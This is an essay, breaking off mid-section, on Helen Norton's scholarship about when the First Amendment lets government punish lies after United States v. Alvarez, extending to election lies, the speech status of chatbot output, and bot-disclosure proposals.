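# Helen Norton on Regulating Lies after United States v. Alvarez, and AI-Generated Falsehood

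## Is there a constitutional right to lie?

Helen Norton is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Colorado who works on free speech and civil rights. Since 2012, Norton has written about when American law lets the government punish a lie. Norton was earlier a senior civil rights official in the federal Justice Department and now also advises Colorado's attorney general as special counsel on constitutional and civil rights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Helen Norton*.

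The Supreme Court addressed the question directly in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to hold a military medal. The nine justices produced three opinions. Six agreed that the law against such claims was invalid, but no five agreed on a rule for judging other laws against lies. Norton's work on lies starts from that lack of a majority rule.

Norton defines a "lie" as a false assertion that the speaker knows is untrue and intends the listener to believe. Some other scholars also count reckless falsehoods, which a speaker utters despite serious doubts about their truth. Under Norton's definition, someone who repeats a wrong date in good faith has said something false but has not lied. An actor who claims on stage to have won a medal is not lying either, because the actor does not intend the audience to believe it.

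### How courts test a law that restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", but courts have never read it as a ban on all regulation of speech. They first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what a speaker says. A ban on false claims about medals is content-based, while a limit on loudspeakers after midnight is not, because it covers sermons and advertisements alike. Courts presume that content-based laws are invalid and usually uphold them only if they pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which few laws pass. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end. Nearly every law survives rational-basis review, the most lenient test. Courts sometimes apply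 intermediate scrutiny, which falls between the two and weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it achieves.

A few historical categories of speech fall outside the usual protection, including incitement, true threats, obscenity, defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation) and fraud (deceiving someone to get money or another thing of value). Perjury, which is lying under oath, is also unprotected. Fraud, defamation and perjury all involve false statements, but the law punishes none of them for falsity alone. Fraud, for example, typically requires proof that the false statement mattered to the transaction and that the victim relied on it and suffered an actual injury.

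Before 2012 the Court often described false statements in general as worthless. Weinstein (2020), in *What Lies Ahead?*, traces this view through cases such as *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), where the Court declared that "there is no constitutional value in false statements of fact". The justices still protected some falsehoods for strategic reasons, because punishing them could scare people out of saying true or valuable things. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. A newspaper that faced heavy damages for every honest error, for example, would hold back true stories that it was not sure it could prove. To prevent this, the Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that public officials could win libel suits only over knowing or reckless falsehoods. On Weinstein's reading, the Court before *Alvarez* did not think that calculated lies deserved even strategic protection.

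Free speech law also relies on counterspeech, which means answering harmful speech with more speech instead of legal penalties. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez* traces the idea to a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. Under strict scrutiny, the government will struggle to show that it needs a criminal penalty if a public rebuttal would undo the damage.

### *United States v. Alvarez*

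In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California, Xavier Alvarez falsely said that he was a retired marine of 25 years and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor in 1987. The medal is the highest American award for valour against an enemy force. Alvarez had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings, but only the medal lie broke a federal law. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely, with up to six months in prison, or a year if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Nothing in the Supreme Court's opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, suggests that Alvarez lied to get a job, money or any privilege. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal on First Amendment grounds. A federal appeals court found the Act invalid, and the Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to three.

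Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the six. The government had argued that false statements have no value in themselves and deserve protection only where punishing them would chill better speech. Kennedy replied that the Court's old remarks about worthless falsehoods all came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legally recognised harm, and that it had never faced a law that "targets falsity and nothing more". The Court had required proof of a knowing or reckless falsehood in order to protect speakers, and Kennedy would not let the government turn that protection into a reason to punish knowing falsehoods everywhere. What troubled him most was the Act's reach. It covered a claim made at any time, in any place, to any person, and a government with that power could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime. (This kind of argument, which rests on the danger of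 the regulator more than on the worth of the speech, is what scholars call negative theory.)

Kennedy then applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of the medal. But as Justia's *United States v. Alvarez* summarises his reasoning, the government had no evidence that false claims dilute the public's view of military awards or that counterspeech would fail. People had thought Alvarez was a phony even before the FBI investigated. Once the lie became public, people ridiculed him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation. The government could also publish a searchable database of medal winners without restricting anyone's speech.

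Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result using a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. He asked whether the Act harmed speech out of proportion to its benefits. He thought strict scrutiny was often right for laws about false statements on philosophy, religion, history and similar subjects, where a ban might suppress a valuable idea. He saw less risk in banning lies about medals, which are easy to check, but the Act still raised two dangers. It covered so many awards, including medals for rifle marksmanship, that someone with a hazy memory might fear prosecution for a careless mistake. Prosecutors could also choose their targets, charging a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero while ignoring the same lie from members of other political groups. Breyer found that nearly all existing laws against false statements require proof of harm or apply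 only where harm is likely, but the Stolen Valor Act had no such limit. He thought Congress could have covered fewer medals, or required proof that the lie caused specific harm or was at least material, meaning capable of affecting someone's decision.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three dissenters, thought the Act was already narrow. It reached only knowing lies about hard facts in the speaker's own life, and Alvarez's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that it would chill no truthful speech. Alito noted that more than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year, and that 24 of the 49 people who identified themselves as recipients in a Library of Congress oral history project had never received it. The Department of Defense had said that the database could list only certain top honours awarded since 2001.

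The facts seem to favor Alito on counterspeech. Alvarez was a public official with opponents and a local press, but many impostors have neither, and two dozen false claims got into a national archive. The figures do not show that anyone thought less of the medal as a result. Kennedy required the government to prove that, so the disagreement is over whether Congress needs such proof or may rely on common sense.

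### What the justices agreed on

Kennedy's opinion is a plurality, meaning it had the most support on the winning side but fewer than five votes. Dorf on Law's *The Right to Lie* (2012) points out that the majority depends on Breyer's concurrence, and Breyer used a different test. Judges can therefore follow the result in *Alvarez*, but the case doesn't settle which test to apply to a new law against some other kind of lie.

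All nine justices did agree that the government may punish some lies, including fraud, defamation and perjury. Norton returned to this point ten years later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies*. She observed that all nine also approved of laws against impersonating a government official and lying to the federal government, although such lies often cost nobody any money. Each of these laws requires something more than falsity. In the Knight Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, Eugene Volokh, another First Amendment scholar, counts five justices (Breyer, Kagan and the three dissenters) who would generally protect even deliberate lies about history, religion, the social sciences and similar subjects. The plurality wanted even broader protection, so it seems that no justice in *Alvarez*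 would have let the government freely police lies on those subjects.

The cases in between are less clear. Kennedy accepted that the government may punish lies that cause "legally cognizable harm" but gave only examples of such harm. Law professors Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Alvarez* that the examples leave room for a good deal of regulation, including laws against lies about how to vote. They also doubt the precedent is stable. When they wrote, only two members of the plurality were still on the Court, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch had voiced alarm about the spread of falsehoods.

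After Alvarez, Congress passed a narrower Stolen Valor Act in 2013. It punishes a false claim to a medal only if the speaker means to gain money, property or some other tangible benefit by it, so the crime is close to ordinary fraud.

### Norton's "Lies and the Constitution"

In *Lies and the Constitution*, Norton (2012) answers "it depends" to the question of whether the First Amendment includes a right to lie. The argument starts from the fact that lies vary. People lie often and for many reasons, some lies are worse than others, and some may do good. Breyer's opinion gives examples of good lies, such as those that comfort the sick, preserve a child's innocence, shield a person from prejudice or stop a panic.

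Because of this variety, Norton argues that courts should presume lies are fully protected, so that the government generally has to satisfy strict scrutiny before it regulates them. Some lies deserve this protection because they have First Amendment value of their own. Many others have no such value, but laws against them would invite officials to overreach or would chill speech that does have it. Under a law against lying about the causes of a war, for example, an official would have to decide what the causes were, and a historian with an unpopular thesis would have reason to keep quiet, whether or not the thesis was right.

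Norton makes an exception for lies about certain objectively verifiable facts within the speaker's personal knowledge. She argues that these lies frustrate the purposes of free speech badly enough that courts may treat them as a "low value" category, which the government may regulate more freely to prevent certain harms. The two conditions seem to matter because they answer the two fears behind the presumption. Officials don't have to rule on a contested question when records can settle the fact, and honest speakers have less reason to fall silent when the fact concerns their own lives, because they will seldom get it wrong. Alvarez knew whether he had received a medal, whereas someone who passes on a false rumour about a vaccine often does not know that it is false and may have no means of finding out.

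Alito relied on the same two features, which made up most of the dissenters' case for upholding the Act. Norton requires more, because a low-value lie is still speech and a law against it must target the right kind of harm. She sorts harms by who suffers them. Second-party harm falls on the listener whom the liar deceives. Third-party harm falls on other people or institutions, as when lies undermine the public trust on which certain government processes rely. Norton thinks that a false claim to a medal, as a lie about the speaker's credentials, might cause significant harm of both kinds.

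Even so, Norton does not let every such harm justify a law, because the First Amendment also serves to stop the government from becoming the final judge of truth. Norton's scheme permits two targets:

- lies that threaten second-party harm in monetary or similarly tangible form;
- lies that cause third-party harm, when they are demonstrably material to high-stakes decisions in circumscribed settings.

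Norton's limits differ because a court can measure lost money wherever the lie took place, but lost trust is diffuse, and a prosecutor could allege it about almost any lie. She therefore counts that kind of harm only on limited occasions when someone has an important decision to make and the lie could change it.

### One lie told in three places

Suppose a man who never served says on three occasions that he holds the Medal of Honor. The example is not Norton's, but the scheme gives fairly definite answers about it. Each time, the claim is verifiable and he knows whether it is true, so the lie always belongs to the low-value category and only the harm varies.

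He first tells the lie in a bar, where his listeners admire him for an evening and lose nothing tangible. Nobody there is making a high-stakes decision, and a bar is far from a circumscribed setting. Under Norton's scheme, the government would not regulate this lie. Breyer used almost the same example, "bar stool braggadocio", to show what was wrong with the Act.

Next he puts the medal on a job application. An employer that hires him because of the medal pays wages to someone it would otherwise have turned down, which is a tangible second-party harm. Norton's test also covers lies that *threaten* such harm, so the government could regulate the lie before he is paid. The plurality agreed on this point, and Kennedy named offers of employment among the valuable things that a person may not obtain by false claims. The answer would be less certain if the employer had no interest in medals, because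 then the lie would threaten no loss.

Finally, he tells the lie to a benefits office to claim a payment reserved for medal holders. Both targets are present here. The office could lose money, and the lie is material to an official decision in a formal setting, where false claims also damage a process that depends on applicants telling the truth. Alito cited an investigation in one region that found that 12 men had defrauded the Department of Veterans Affairs of more than $1.4 million. No justice in *Alvarez* doubted that the government could punish this sort of fraud.

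Alvarez's lie falls somewhere between a lie told in a bar and one told on a job application. He spoke at an official meeting, to people who had an interest in knowing what sort of man sat on their water board. But he already had the seat, and nothing in the opinions suggests that the board was about to make a decision that depended on his war record. He would probably go free under Norton's two targets. The case against him would be much stronger if he had told the same lie to win an appointment to the board.

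### The trouble with drawing lines

Under a scheme like this, courts must draw many distinctions, and Alito thought such distinctions produced absurd results. He imagined a homeless man who gets a dollar by falsely claiming to be a decorated veteran. If a law may punish that lie because the man received money, but may not punish lies that damage the whole system of military honours, then the dollar seems to count for more under the Constitution than the honours system does. The lie told in a bar raises the same problem, since it is unclear whether the lie causes tangible harm if a listener buys the supposed hero a drink.

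Norton concedes that the distinctions are uncomfortable, but argues that lies are too numerous and varied for a blanket rule in either direction. Full First Amendment protection for all lies would cover perjury and fraud, which no justice has been willing to accept. If lies had no protection, the government could prosecute people for white lies and barroom boasts, and could choose whom to prosecute. Norton does not think Breyer's balancing test removes the discomfort, but values the test because it makes judges weigh the competing interests openly.

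This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single rule for all lies, but a weaker one to Alito, who accepted that laws against lies about history or science would be dangerous and objected to where his colleagues had drawn the line. Norton's later essay partly answers his objection. Norton argues that the Court's preference for tangible harms does not mean that other harms are slight. Harms that are hard to prove give officials more room for bias and error when they decide whom to charge. That explains why financial harm might justify a law when an insult to the medal does not. But one Medal of Honor recipient, whom Alito quoted, described false claims as a slap in the face to veterans who had earned their medals, and under Norton's scheme that injury alone would not justify a criminal law.

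## When should courts distrust a government that punishes lies?

Norton's point about officials' bias and error comes from the 2022 Knight Institute essay, which examines how far distrust of government should decide cases about lies. Affirmative theories of free speech hold that the Constitution protects speech because it does some good, such as helping people govern themselves or learn the truth. Negative theory is based instead on the danger of letting the government regulate speech, so it can protect even worthless speech. The two are compatible, and judges often rely on both.

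Norton's clearest example of negative theory is *Alvarez*, where both sides agreed that the Stolen Valor Act neither punished nor chilled any valuable speech. Kennedy's plurality still struck the Act down, comparing the power to list forbidden falsehoods with "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The Court reasoned similarly in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), where a church challenged a town code that set different rules for different kinds of outdoor sign. All nine justices agreed that the code was invalid, but the majority also said that every law that sorts speech by content must face strict scrutiny, even without evidence of bad motives, because future officials might misuse it. An inspector who disliked the church's teachings, for example, could use the code to stop it from telling people where it held services. Justices Breyer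 and Kagan rejected this rule. Breyer pointed to securities law, consumer protection and other fields where the government has long regulated speech by content. Kagan would have reserved strict scrutiny for laws that favour a viewpoint, close off a whole topic or otherwise raise a "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot".

Norton sides with Breyer and Kagan because distrust without limits always counts against regulation and would leave elected officials unable to solve urgent problems. Norton describes three ways for judges to use negative theory. They can make it the rule of decision, striking down a law when they see evidence of bad motives or incompetence, regardless of the speech's value. They can use it as a tiebreaker, so that the government loses close cases. Or they can weigh the risk of abuse against the harm the lie could cause, as Breyer did in *Alvarez*.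 Norton's insistence on comparing risks seems to fit the third approach best.

### Learning whom to distrust

Norton takes an account of trust from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Whether we trust people depends on whether we think they have the motive and the competence to look after our interests, which we judge from experience. Trust therefore varies with time and circumstances. It is also comparative, because people who refuse to trust the government must usually rely on someone else, and experience sometimes gives them more reason to fear a powerful private speaker than to fear officials. Norton also cites a caution from the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson that distrust can rest on snap judgements or stereotypes, so people should check its basis.

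In 1987 the legal scholar Ronald Cass proposed that courts start from the abuses that led Americans to adopt the First Amendment, work out what those abuses had in common, and look for the same features in modern laws. The framers worried most about press licensing, which let officials decide who could publish, and seditious libel, the crime of criticising the government. Cass found that both came from officials' desire to protect themselves or their intolerance of unorthodox ideas. A law that shows neither motive may be an ordinary effort to prevent harm, and it deserves less suspicion.

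Norton concludes that courts should ask whether the government is dangerous in a particular setting instead of assuming that it is. Self-interest and intolerance are reasons for distrust, and so is incompetence, since officials may know too little about a subject or exaggerate a danger. Another reason is unfair surprise, when people do not realise that a lie could be a crime. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that an investigator who could not prove a suspected offence might surprise the suspect with a question about it and turn the false denial into a new crime. The last reason, unbounded discretion, explains much of *Alvarez*, because the Stolen Valor Act applied to every conversation in the country and let prosecutors choose almost freely which liars to charge.

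Legislators can reduce distrust by limiting that choice. The False Statements Act, for example, covers only lies told to the federal government about official matters. Norton also argues that courts should be less suspicious when listeners cannot protect themselves by leaving or answering back, as may happen when the speaker has far more information or power.

### Lies that change what the listener does

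Kennedy and Breyer both wanted a law against lies to require something more than falsity, but neither defined what that was. Breyer wrote of "specific", "particular" and "tangible" harm, and Norton asks whether these words mean different things. In the laws that all nine justices approved, Norton finds a kind of harm that need not involve money or reputation. A lie can be punishable because the liar intends it to change the listener's behavior to the liar's advantage, or because it is predictably capable of doing so.

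The listener may lose very little from a lie that the government punishes. In *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), a man pretended to be an FBI agent to get someone to tell him where another person was. The listener lost no money but gave up information that a stranger would not have got, and the Supreme Court held that the federal impersonation law could reach such a lie. Impersonation laws also cover people who pose as officials with no power to arrest anyone. Reason cites a 1987 New Jersey case in which a court upheld the conviction of a newspaper reporter who posed as a morgue employee to question a homicide victim's mother. Norton's account appears to cover that lie too, although a county could use such a law against a reporter whose stories had embarrassed it.

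Lies to the government can also change its conduct. A false tip may send investigators after the wrong person, wasting time they would have spent elsewhere. This justification for punishing lies is weaker when a guilty suspect simply denies the crime. Investigators often expect that lie and may not believe it, but the False Statements Act can still apply.

In *Lies To Manipulate, Misappropriate, and Acquire Government Power*, Norton (2015) classified these lies by their effect on public power. Someone who lies to an agency manipulates public power, while someone who poses as an officer misappropriates it. Both can harm the public as well as the person who hears the lie. Norton also suggested reading Breyer's vague terms as different degrees of risk. On this reading, a listener who relies on the lie has suffered specific harm. The intent to manipulate creates a risk that the liar will manipulate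 someone's choice, and a material lie increases that risk.

In the 2022 essay, Norton treats impersonation as one example of a broader category, lies about the source of speech. Listeners often judge whether to believe a message by who sent it, so a speaker can mislead them by lying only about the source. In an Oregon case from 1968, a candidate who did not hold the office urged voters to "re-elect" her. During the 2016 election, Facebook pages that falsely claimed to come from two Black men told Black users to boycott the vote. Norton also briefly mentions deepfakes as an example. The Court has long upheld laws that make political advertisers identify themselves, because voters use that information.

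Lies about when or how to vote can directly deprive someone of their vote, even if they don't hide the speaker's identity. Norton sees a strong case for regulating them because the facts are easy to verify and the effect on the listener is predictable. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court remarked in passing that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

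If the government could punish any lie meant to change what listeners do, it could punish almost any political lie, including a candidate's lie about unemployment. Courts would also need Norton's other limits to protect such speech. An election office can settle whether the polls close at eight, but a prosecutor deciding whether a candidate lied about the economy must choose among statistics and may work for that candidate's opponent.

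### Evidence and common sense

Norton also criticises how judges explain their distrust. They can make a hard case look easy by playing down the harm of a lie, as Breyer did when he suggested that lies in families often do little damage. The legal scholar Jill Elaine Hasday has documented lies between intimates that caused serious physical and financial harm. Judges also tend to overrate counterspeech. Norton cites G.S. Hans, who argues that courts favour counterspeech more because it offers an alternative to regulation than because it works. A rebuttal may come too late for someone who has already missed the vote, and a person whose partner is lying may not know there is anything to rebut.

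Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, extends this criticism to threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a speaker consciously disregarded the risk of frightening the target. (Norton was on the legal team for Colorado, which lost.) The majority described in detail how prosecutions might frighten speakers into silence but said little about how threats silence their targets. The target, a musician, had cancelled performances after a stranger sent her hundreds of messages. Norton also cites a survey in which 37 per cent of female journalists who had experienced threats, harassment or attacks said they avoided certain stories. Counterspeech offers little help, since only 9 per cent of stalking victims who tried to discourage their stalkers reported an improvement.

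Counterman offered no evidence that Colorado's easier standard of proof had chilled anyone's speech. Norton accepts that the Court could worry about a chilling effect anyway, but argues that it should give equal weight to the fear on the other side. The same reasoning seems to apply to lies. If judges can assume that a law will silence honest speakers, it would be odd to forbid them to assume that false voting instructions will keep some people from voting.

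But common sense is a poor guide when a harm is diffuse. Norton shares the Court's intuition about lies that change conduct, though she admits that it is hard to predict when the Court will ask for evidence. Pearlstein's *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment* (2022) shows how inconsistent the justices have been. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy demanded a "direct causal link" between the restriction on speech and the injury it was meant to prevent. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place largely because of a long-standing consensus that such limits were needed. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the majority simply declared that the appearance of influence would not make voters lose faith in democracy.

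Pearlstein proposes setting burdens of proof and standards of causation, as other areas of law do when fallible officials must decide facts. This would strengthen Norton's approach. A court might rely on common sense to find that a lie about a polling date causes harm, since a voter only has to believe it to be harmed, but require evidence that a lie has weakened public confidence in an institution. Without some such rule, judges could decide whether a harm is obvious or speculative based on whether they liked the law.

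### Officials who are not yet in office

The *Reed* majority had a good reason not to judge officials case by case. A statute usually outlasts the people who passed it, so a court that upholds it because they seem honest also lets their successors use it. Norton cites Vincent Blasi's argument that judges should design free speech law for "the worst of times", when governments are most likely to suppress dissent. She uses it to show that trust changes over time, but it also supports firm rules set in advance. *Lies and the Law*, the introduction to the Knight Institute's essay series, describes judges' fears as well justified after the first Trump presidency, when the president deflected attention from his own lies by accusing opponents of "fake news".

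Norton's best answer is that some of the triggers concern a law's wording. A ban on knowingly giving voters the wrong election date gives a hostile prosecutor little room for abuse. Future officials are a greater danger when a law uses vague terms and a court upholds it mainly because the current government seems well-meaning. Honest speakers would still face some uncertainty under the narrow ban until courts ruled on it. But *Reed* also leaves them some uncertainty, because judges still make exceptions to strict scrutiny and a few laws survive it.

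Mark Tushnet, another constitutional scholar, would give judges a more definite question. He accepts John Stuart Mill's argument that an honest falsehood can be useful because it makes people examine why they believe the truth. A lie has no such value, since any benefit from checking one's beliefs probably isn't worth the time and attention. But a court may mistake an honest falsehood for a lie, because jurors who think a statement is obviously false may conclude that the speaker must have known it was false.

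Tushnet thinks this mistake is most likely when people disagree about whose word to trust, which he calls epistemic disagreement. Many people sincerely believed that Barack Obama was not born in Hawaii because they distrusted the authorities that held the birth record. There is normally no such dispute about the location of a polling station, and nobody seriously disputes the military's authority to say who holds its medals. A legislature that bans one narrow kind of lie also has other work to do, so it doesn't need to keep finding lies to justify its existence, as a permanent Ministry of Truth would. Tushnet therefore thinks *Alvarez* was wrongly decided, although the government's own arguments may have left the Court little choice.

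Norton and Tushnet both look at institutions, but they emphasise different dangers. The Stolen Valor Act covered a narrow subject, so jurors were unlikely to confuse a mistake with a lie. However, it applied in any setting, and prosecutors could have used it against a pacifist while ignoring others who told the same lie. Tushnet's argument addresses the risk of juror error well but does little about selective prosecution. He also reports that when he tried to draft broader bans, such as one on lies about voting procedures in general, they covered genuine disagreements too. His approach might therefore require a legislature to pass a separate law for each kind of lie.

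### Lies about who won

Volokh extends the comparison of institutions in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He argues that courts can punish a lie about whether one person took a bribe because scholars and journalists will rarely investigate it thoroughly. Lies about history, science or the government are different because people outside the courts have the ability and the incentive to correct them. Volokh would therefore allow narrow laws against lies about when, where and how to vote, especially because there may be no time to correct them. He tentatively opposes broader bans on campaign lies because political opponents could file bogus complaints just before an election, and the authorities might not resolve them until after the vote.

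Lies about election results are the hardest case for all these scholars. In *Election Lies*, Shanor (2025) argues that the First Amendment does not protect such a lie if the speaker knows it is false or recklessly disregards the truth. Voters cannot count the ballots themselves, so they depend on what others tell them, and democracy requires some agreement on who won. She also argues that if the government may punish lies about how to vote, it may punish lies about the outcome. Shanor would still protect many other political lies, out of respect for citizens as equals and because officials could abuse a wider power.

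Pearlstein agrees that the government has a compelling interest in protecting elections and voters' confidence in them. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 41 per cent of Americans doubted that votes would be cast and counted accurately, and pollsters mainly blamed unsubstantiated fraud claims. She notes that federal prosecutors have already charged Russians with conspiring to defraud the United States through election disinformation. She is less certain that prosecuting Americans who organised a campaign of lies about vote counts would pass strict scrutiny, because the government would have to show that prosecution was necessary, and it might first try less restrictive measures, such as labels on false claims. The evidence that such measures work is also mixed, since corrections sometimes harden the original belief.

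The history Volokh recounts gives courts a strong reason for caution. Under the Sedition Act of 1798, a court convicted Thomas Cooper over supposed falsehoods such as his claim that the country was borrowing at eight per cent "in time of peace", though whether the undeclared conflict with France counted as peace was a matter of opinion. In another case of the period, Justice James Iredell blamed lies about the government for an armed rebellion that had cost nearly two million dollars to put down. Pearlstein tries to separate modern laws from this past by requiring an intent to disrupt government, not merely to damage officials' reputations. But the distinction is less secure than it looks, because Iredell was also worried about disruption.

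Under Norton's triggers, courts would have good reason to distrust a government that enforced a general ban on lies about election results. The winners would often control the prosecutors and have an obvious interest in treating doubts about their victory as lies. Many speakers would also sincerely believe the false claims, because they trust different sources. A narrower law, covering only knowingly false evidence submitted to the officials who certify the count, would be much easier to defend under Norton's approach. It would not apply to speech at rallies or on social media, and the lies it punished would threaten a specific official decision.

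## Does it matter that a machine produced the falsehood?

The two targets in Norton's 2012 scheme depend on the harm a lie does, regardless of who tells it. *(At Least) Thirteen Ways of Looking at Election Lies* (Norton, 2018) classifies lies in other ways, including by speaker, motive, audience and means of delivery. The speaker matters partly because some lies have First Amendment value as exercises of autonomy, such as those people tell to protect their privacy or choose how they appear to others. Norton suggests that foreign, robotic, corporate and governmental liars may have a weaker claim to that autonomy.

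A liar's identity can also make the lie more dangerous, as when a government or a foreign power deceives voters, and it may affect which remedy works. Norton suggests that computer code may be best at restraining lies by robots, markets those by corporations, social norms those by candidates, and law those by governments, then adds "Maybe." Her caution is sensible because these categories overlap. If a foreign government runs automated accounts that pose as American voters, a platform can write code to remove them, but the government can open new ones.

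### Protecting speech for the listener's sake

Norton had already considered whether the First Amendment covers machine speech. Coverage means only that a court must apply free speech law, and the government may still win. In *Siri-ously?*, Massaro and Norton (2016) argued that existing law contains surprisingly few barriers to covering speech by "strong AI", a hypothetical machine that can actually think. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski (2017) developed the argument in *Siri-ously 2.0*, reasoning that courts and scholars increasingly justify free speech by its value to listeners and by the need to limit government power, and that neither reason requires a human speaker. For example, a reader can learn a fact from a machine as well as from a person.

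The authors accept that this result may seem odd or even dangerous, but attribute the oddity to free speech law rather than the technology. They also argue that listeners' interests can justify regulating machine speech as well as protecting it. In *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?*, a review of the second article, Bartow (2017) suggests that the free speech scholar Edwin Baker would have pressed them to focus on human liberty. Norton acknowledges that the emphasis on listeners doesn't fit one theory, which values speech as the speaker's self-expression.

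Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, thinks Massaro and Norton correctly predicted that machines would produce speech that belongs to no human, but rejects their legal conclusion. Salib argues that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights, even though everything Massaro and Norton say in favour of AI speakers is also true of them. Belgians, for example, contribute to culture, seek the truth and value their autonomy. According to Salib, non-humans have no First Amendment rights either.

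Salib also denies that a chatbot's answer is the speech of the company or the user. Developers design these systems to produce text on almost any subject and cannot predict what that text will be. Users ask questions because they want something they haven't already thought of. If a user reads a chatbot's slogan and then posts it, the slogan becomes the user's speech only when it is posted.

On this view, the First Amendment still protects people's interest in hearing what the machine produces, or in using it as a tool for their own speech, but laws that burden those interests face less demanding tests in court. Salib thinks laws against false outputs would pass these tests fairly easily. Courts protect some human falsehoods to avoid chilling the valuable speech mixed in with them, but the government may chill the output of a machine, which has no rights. Salib adds that lawmakers must be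 even-handed and police factual accuracy, not orthodoxy.

Much of the argument depends on that condition, and Norton's work on distrust gives reasons not to take it for granted. Officials who punished false chatbot answers about history or politics would still have to rule on contested questions. There could also still be a chilling effect, because the company that runs the chatbot fears fines and might block every question about living politicians to be safe. Its users would then lose true answers along with false ones. The disagreement matters much less for a fact such as a polling station's opening hours, which Norton would also let the government protect against lies.

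Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, go further than Salib. They argue that a language model predicts likely sequences of words without intending to communicate anything, so its output is not speech, and users have little or no right to receive it. They limit the claim to general-purpose models and allow that output may become speech when a developer directs the model to produce a particular message. But their position gives listeners too little protection. If a government ordered chatbots to omit criticism of its policies, users would have little ground to object, even though they would be the ones denied that information.

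American courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage. But she found the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The second finding is closer to Norton's emphasis on listeners than to the view of Atkinson and colleagues.

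The parties settled in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* described that case as still in its early stages. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, whose author believes the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, predicts that such protection would defeat most injury claims, including those for negligence.

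### Telling people that a message came from a machine

Norton makes her most specific proposal about machine speech in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018). The paper responds to Ronald Collins and David Skover, who argue in their book *Robotica* that the law should protect robotic speech because people find it useful, whether or not the robot intends anything. Norton agrees that the First Amendment covers such speech but thinks an approach centred on listeners must also count the ways the speech can hurt them.

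Robots help people produce more speech with less effort, but more speech is not always better for listeners. Norton cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that listeners' attention is now scarcer than speech. Someone who wants to suppress a message can therefore bury it under others instead of banning it. Wu gives the example of China, where researchers found that the government focused less on removing forbidden content than on distracting people and praising itself. Norton also cites evidence of Russian attempts to use bots to manipulate American voters in 2016. Bots can make a topic "trend" by promoting it automatically, so readers may think many people are behind it when only a few are.

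Usefulness to listeners is also a poor guide when listeners want different things. An internet troll's friends may enjoy a post because it upsets its target. Norton therefore looks to areas where the law already restricts speakers to protect their audience. The government may ban false or misleading advertising because it is worthless to consumers. It may also sometimes prohibit professionals from giving clients inaccurate advice and require them to disclose certain facts.

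Norton proposes letting the government require speakers to disclose that a message comes from a machine. Because people judge a message partly by its source, hiding the source usually helps the speaker and harms the audience. Norton again points to campaign disclosure laws, which the Supreme Court upheld even in *Citizens United*, where it struck down limits on corporate political spending. Norton makes an exception for anonymous speakers who reasonably fear retaliation, such as whistleblowers, because their audience gains more from hearing about misconduct than from knowing who reported it.

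Campaign rules, however, reveal who paid for or delivered a message, while a robotic label reveals only that a machine produced it. This difference affects Norton's exception, because a whistleblower who distributes documents through an automated account could label the account as automated without giving a name. The whistleblower would risk retaliation mainly if the law also required the operator's identity. Omitting that identity is safer for dissidents but gives voters less information, because a foreign intelligence agency and a local charity could use the same label.

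A legislature would also have to decide how much machine involvement makes a message robotic. An account that posts thousands of messages without human review is an easy case. But a worker who asks a chatbot to reword a complaint, then checks and signs it, has adopted the words in Salib's sense. A compulsory label might lead readers to discount that worker's genuine grievance. Laws that force people to speak can also face strict scrutiny, although Atkinson and colleagues note that courts review purely factual commercial disclosures less strictly. Norton's proposal is therefore easiest to defend when automated accounts pose as people.

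### Can a chatbot lie?

Disclosure does little for people who already know they are using a chatbot but receive a false answer. Norton's work on lies does not fit this situation neatly either. A theory centred on listeners can protect words that nobody intended, but Norton's definition of a lie requires a speaker who knows the statement is false and intends the listener to believe it. The analysis below is an inference from that definition, and Norton does not make it in these works.

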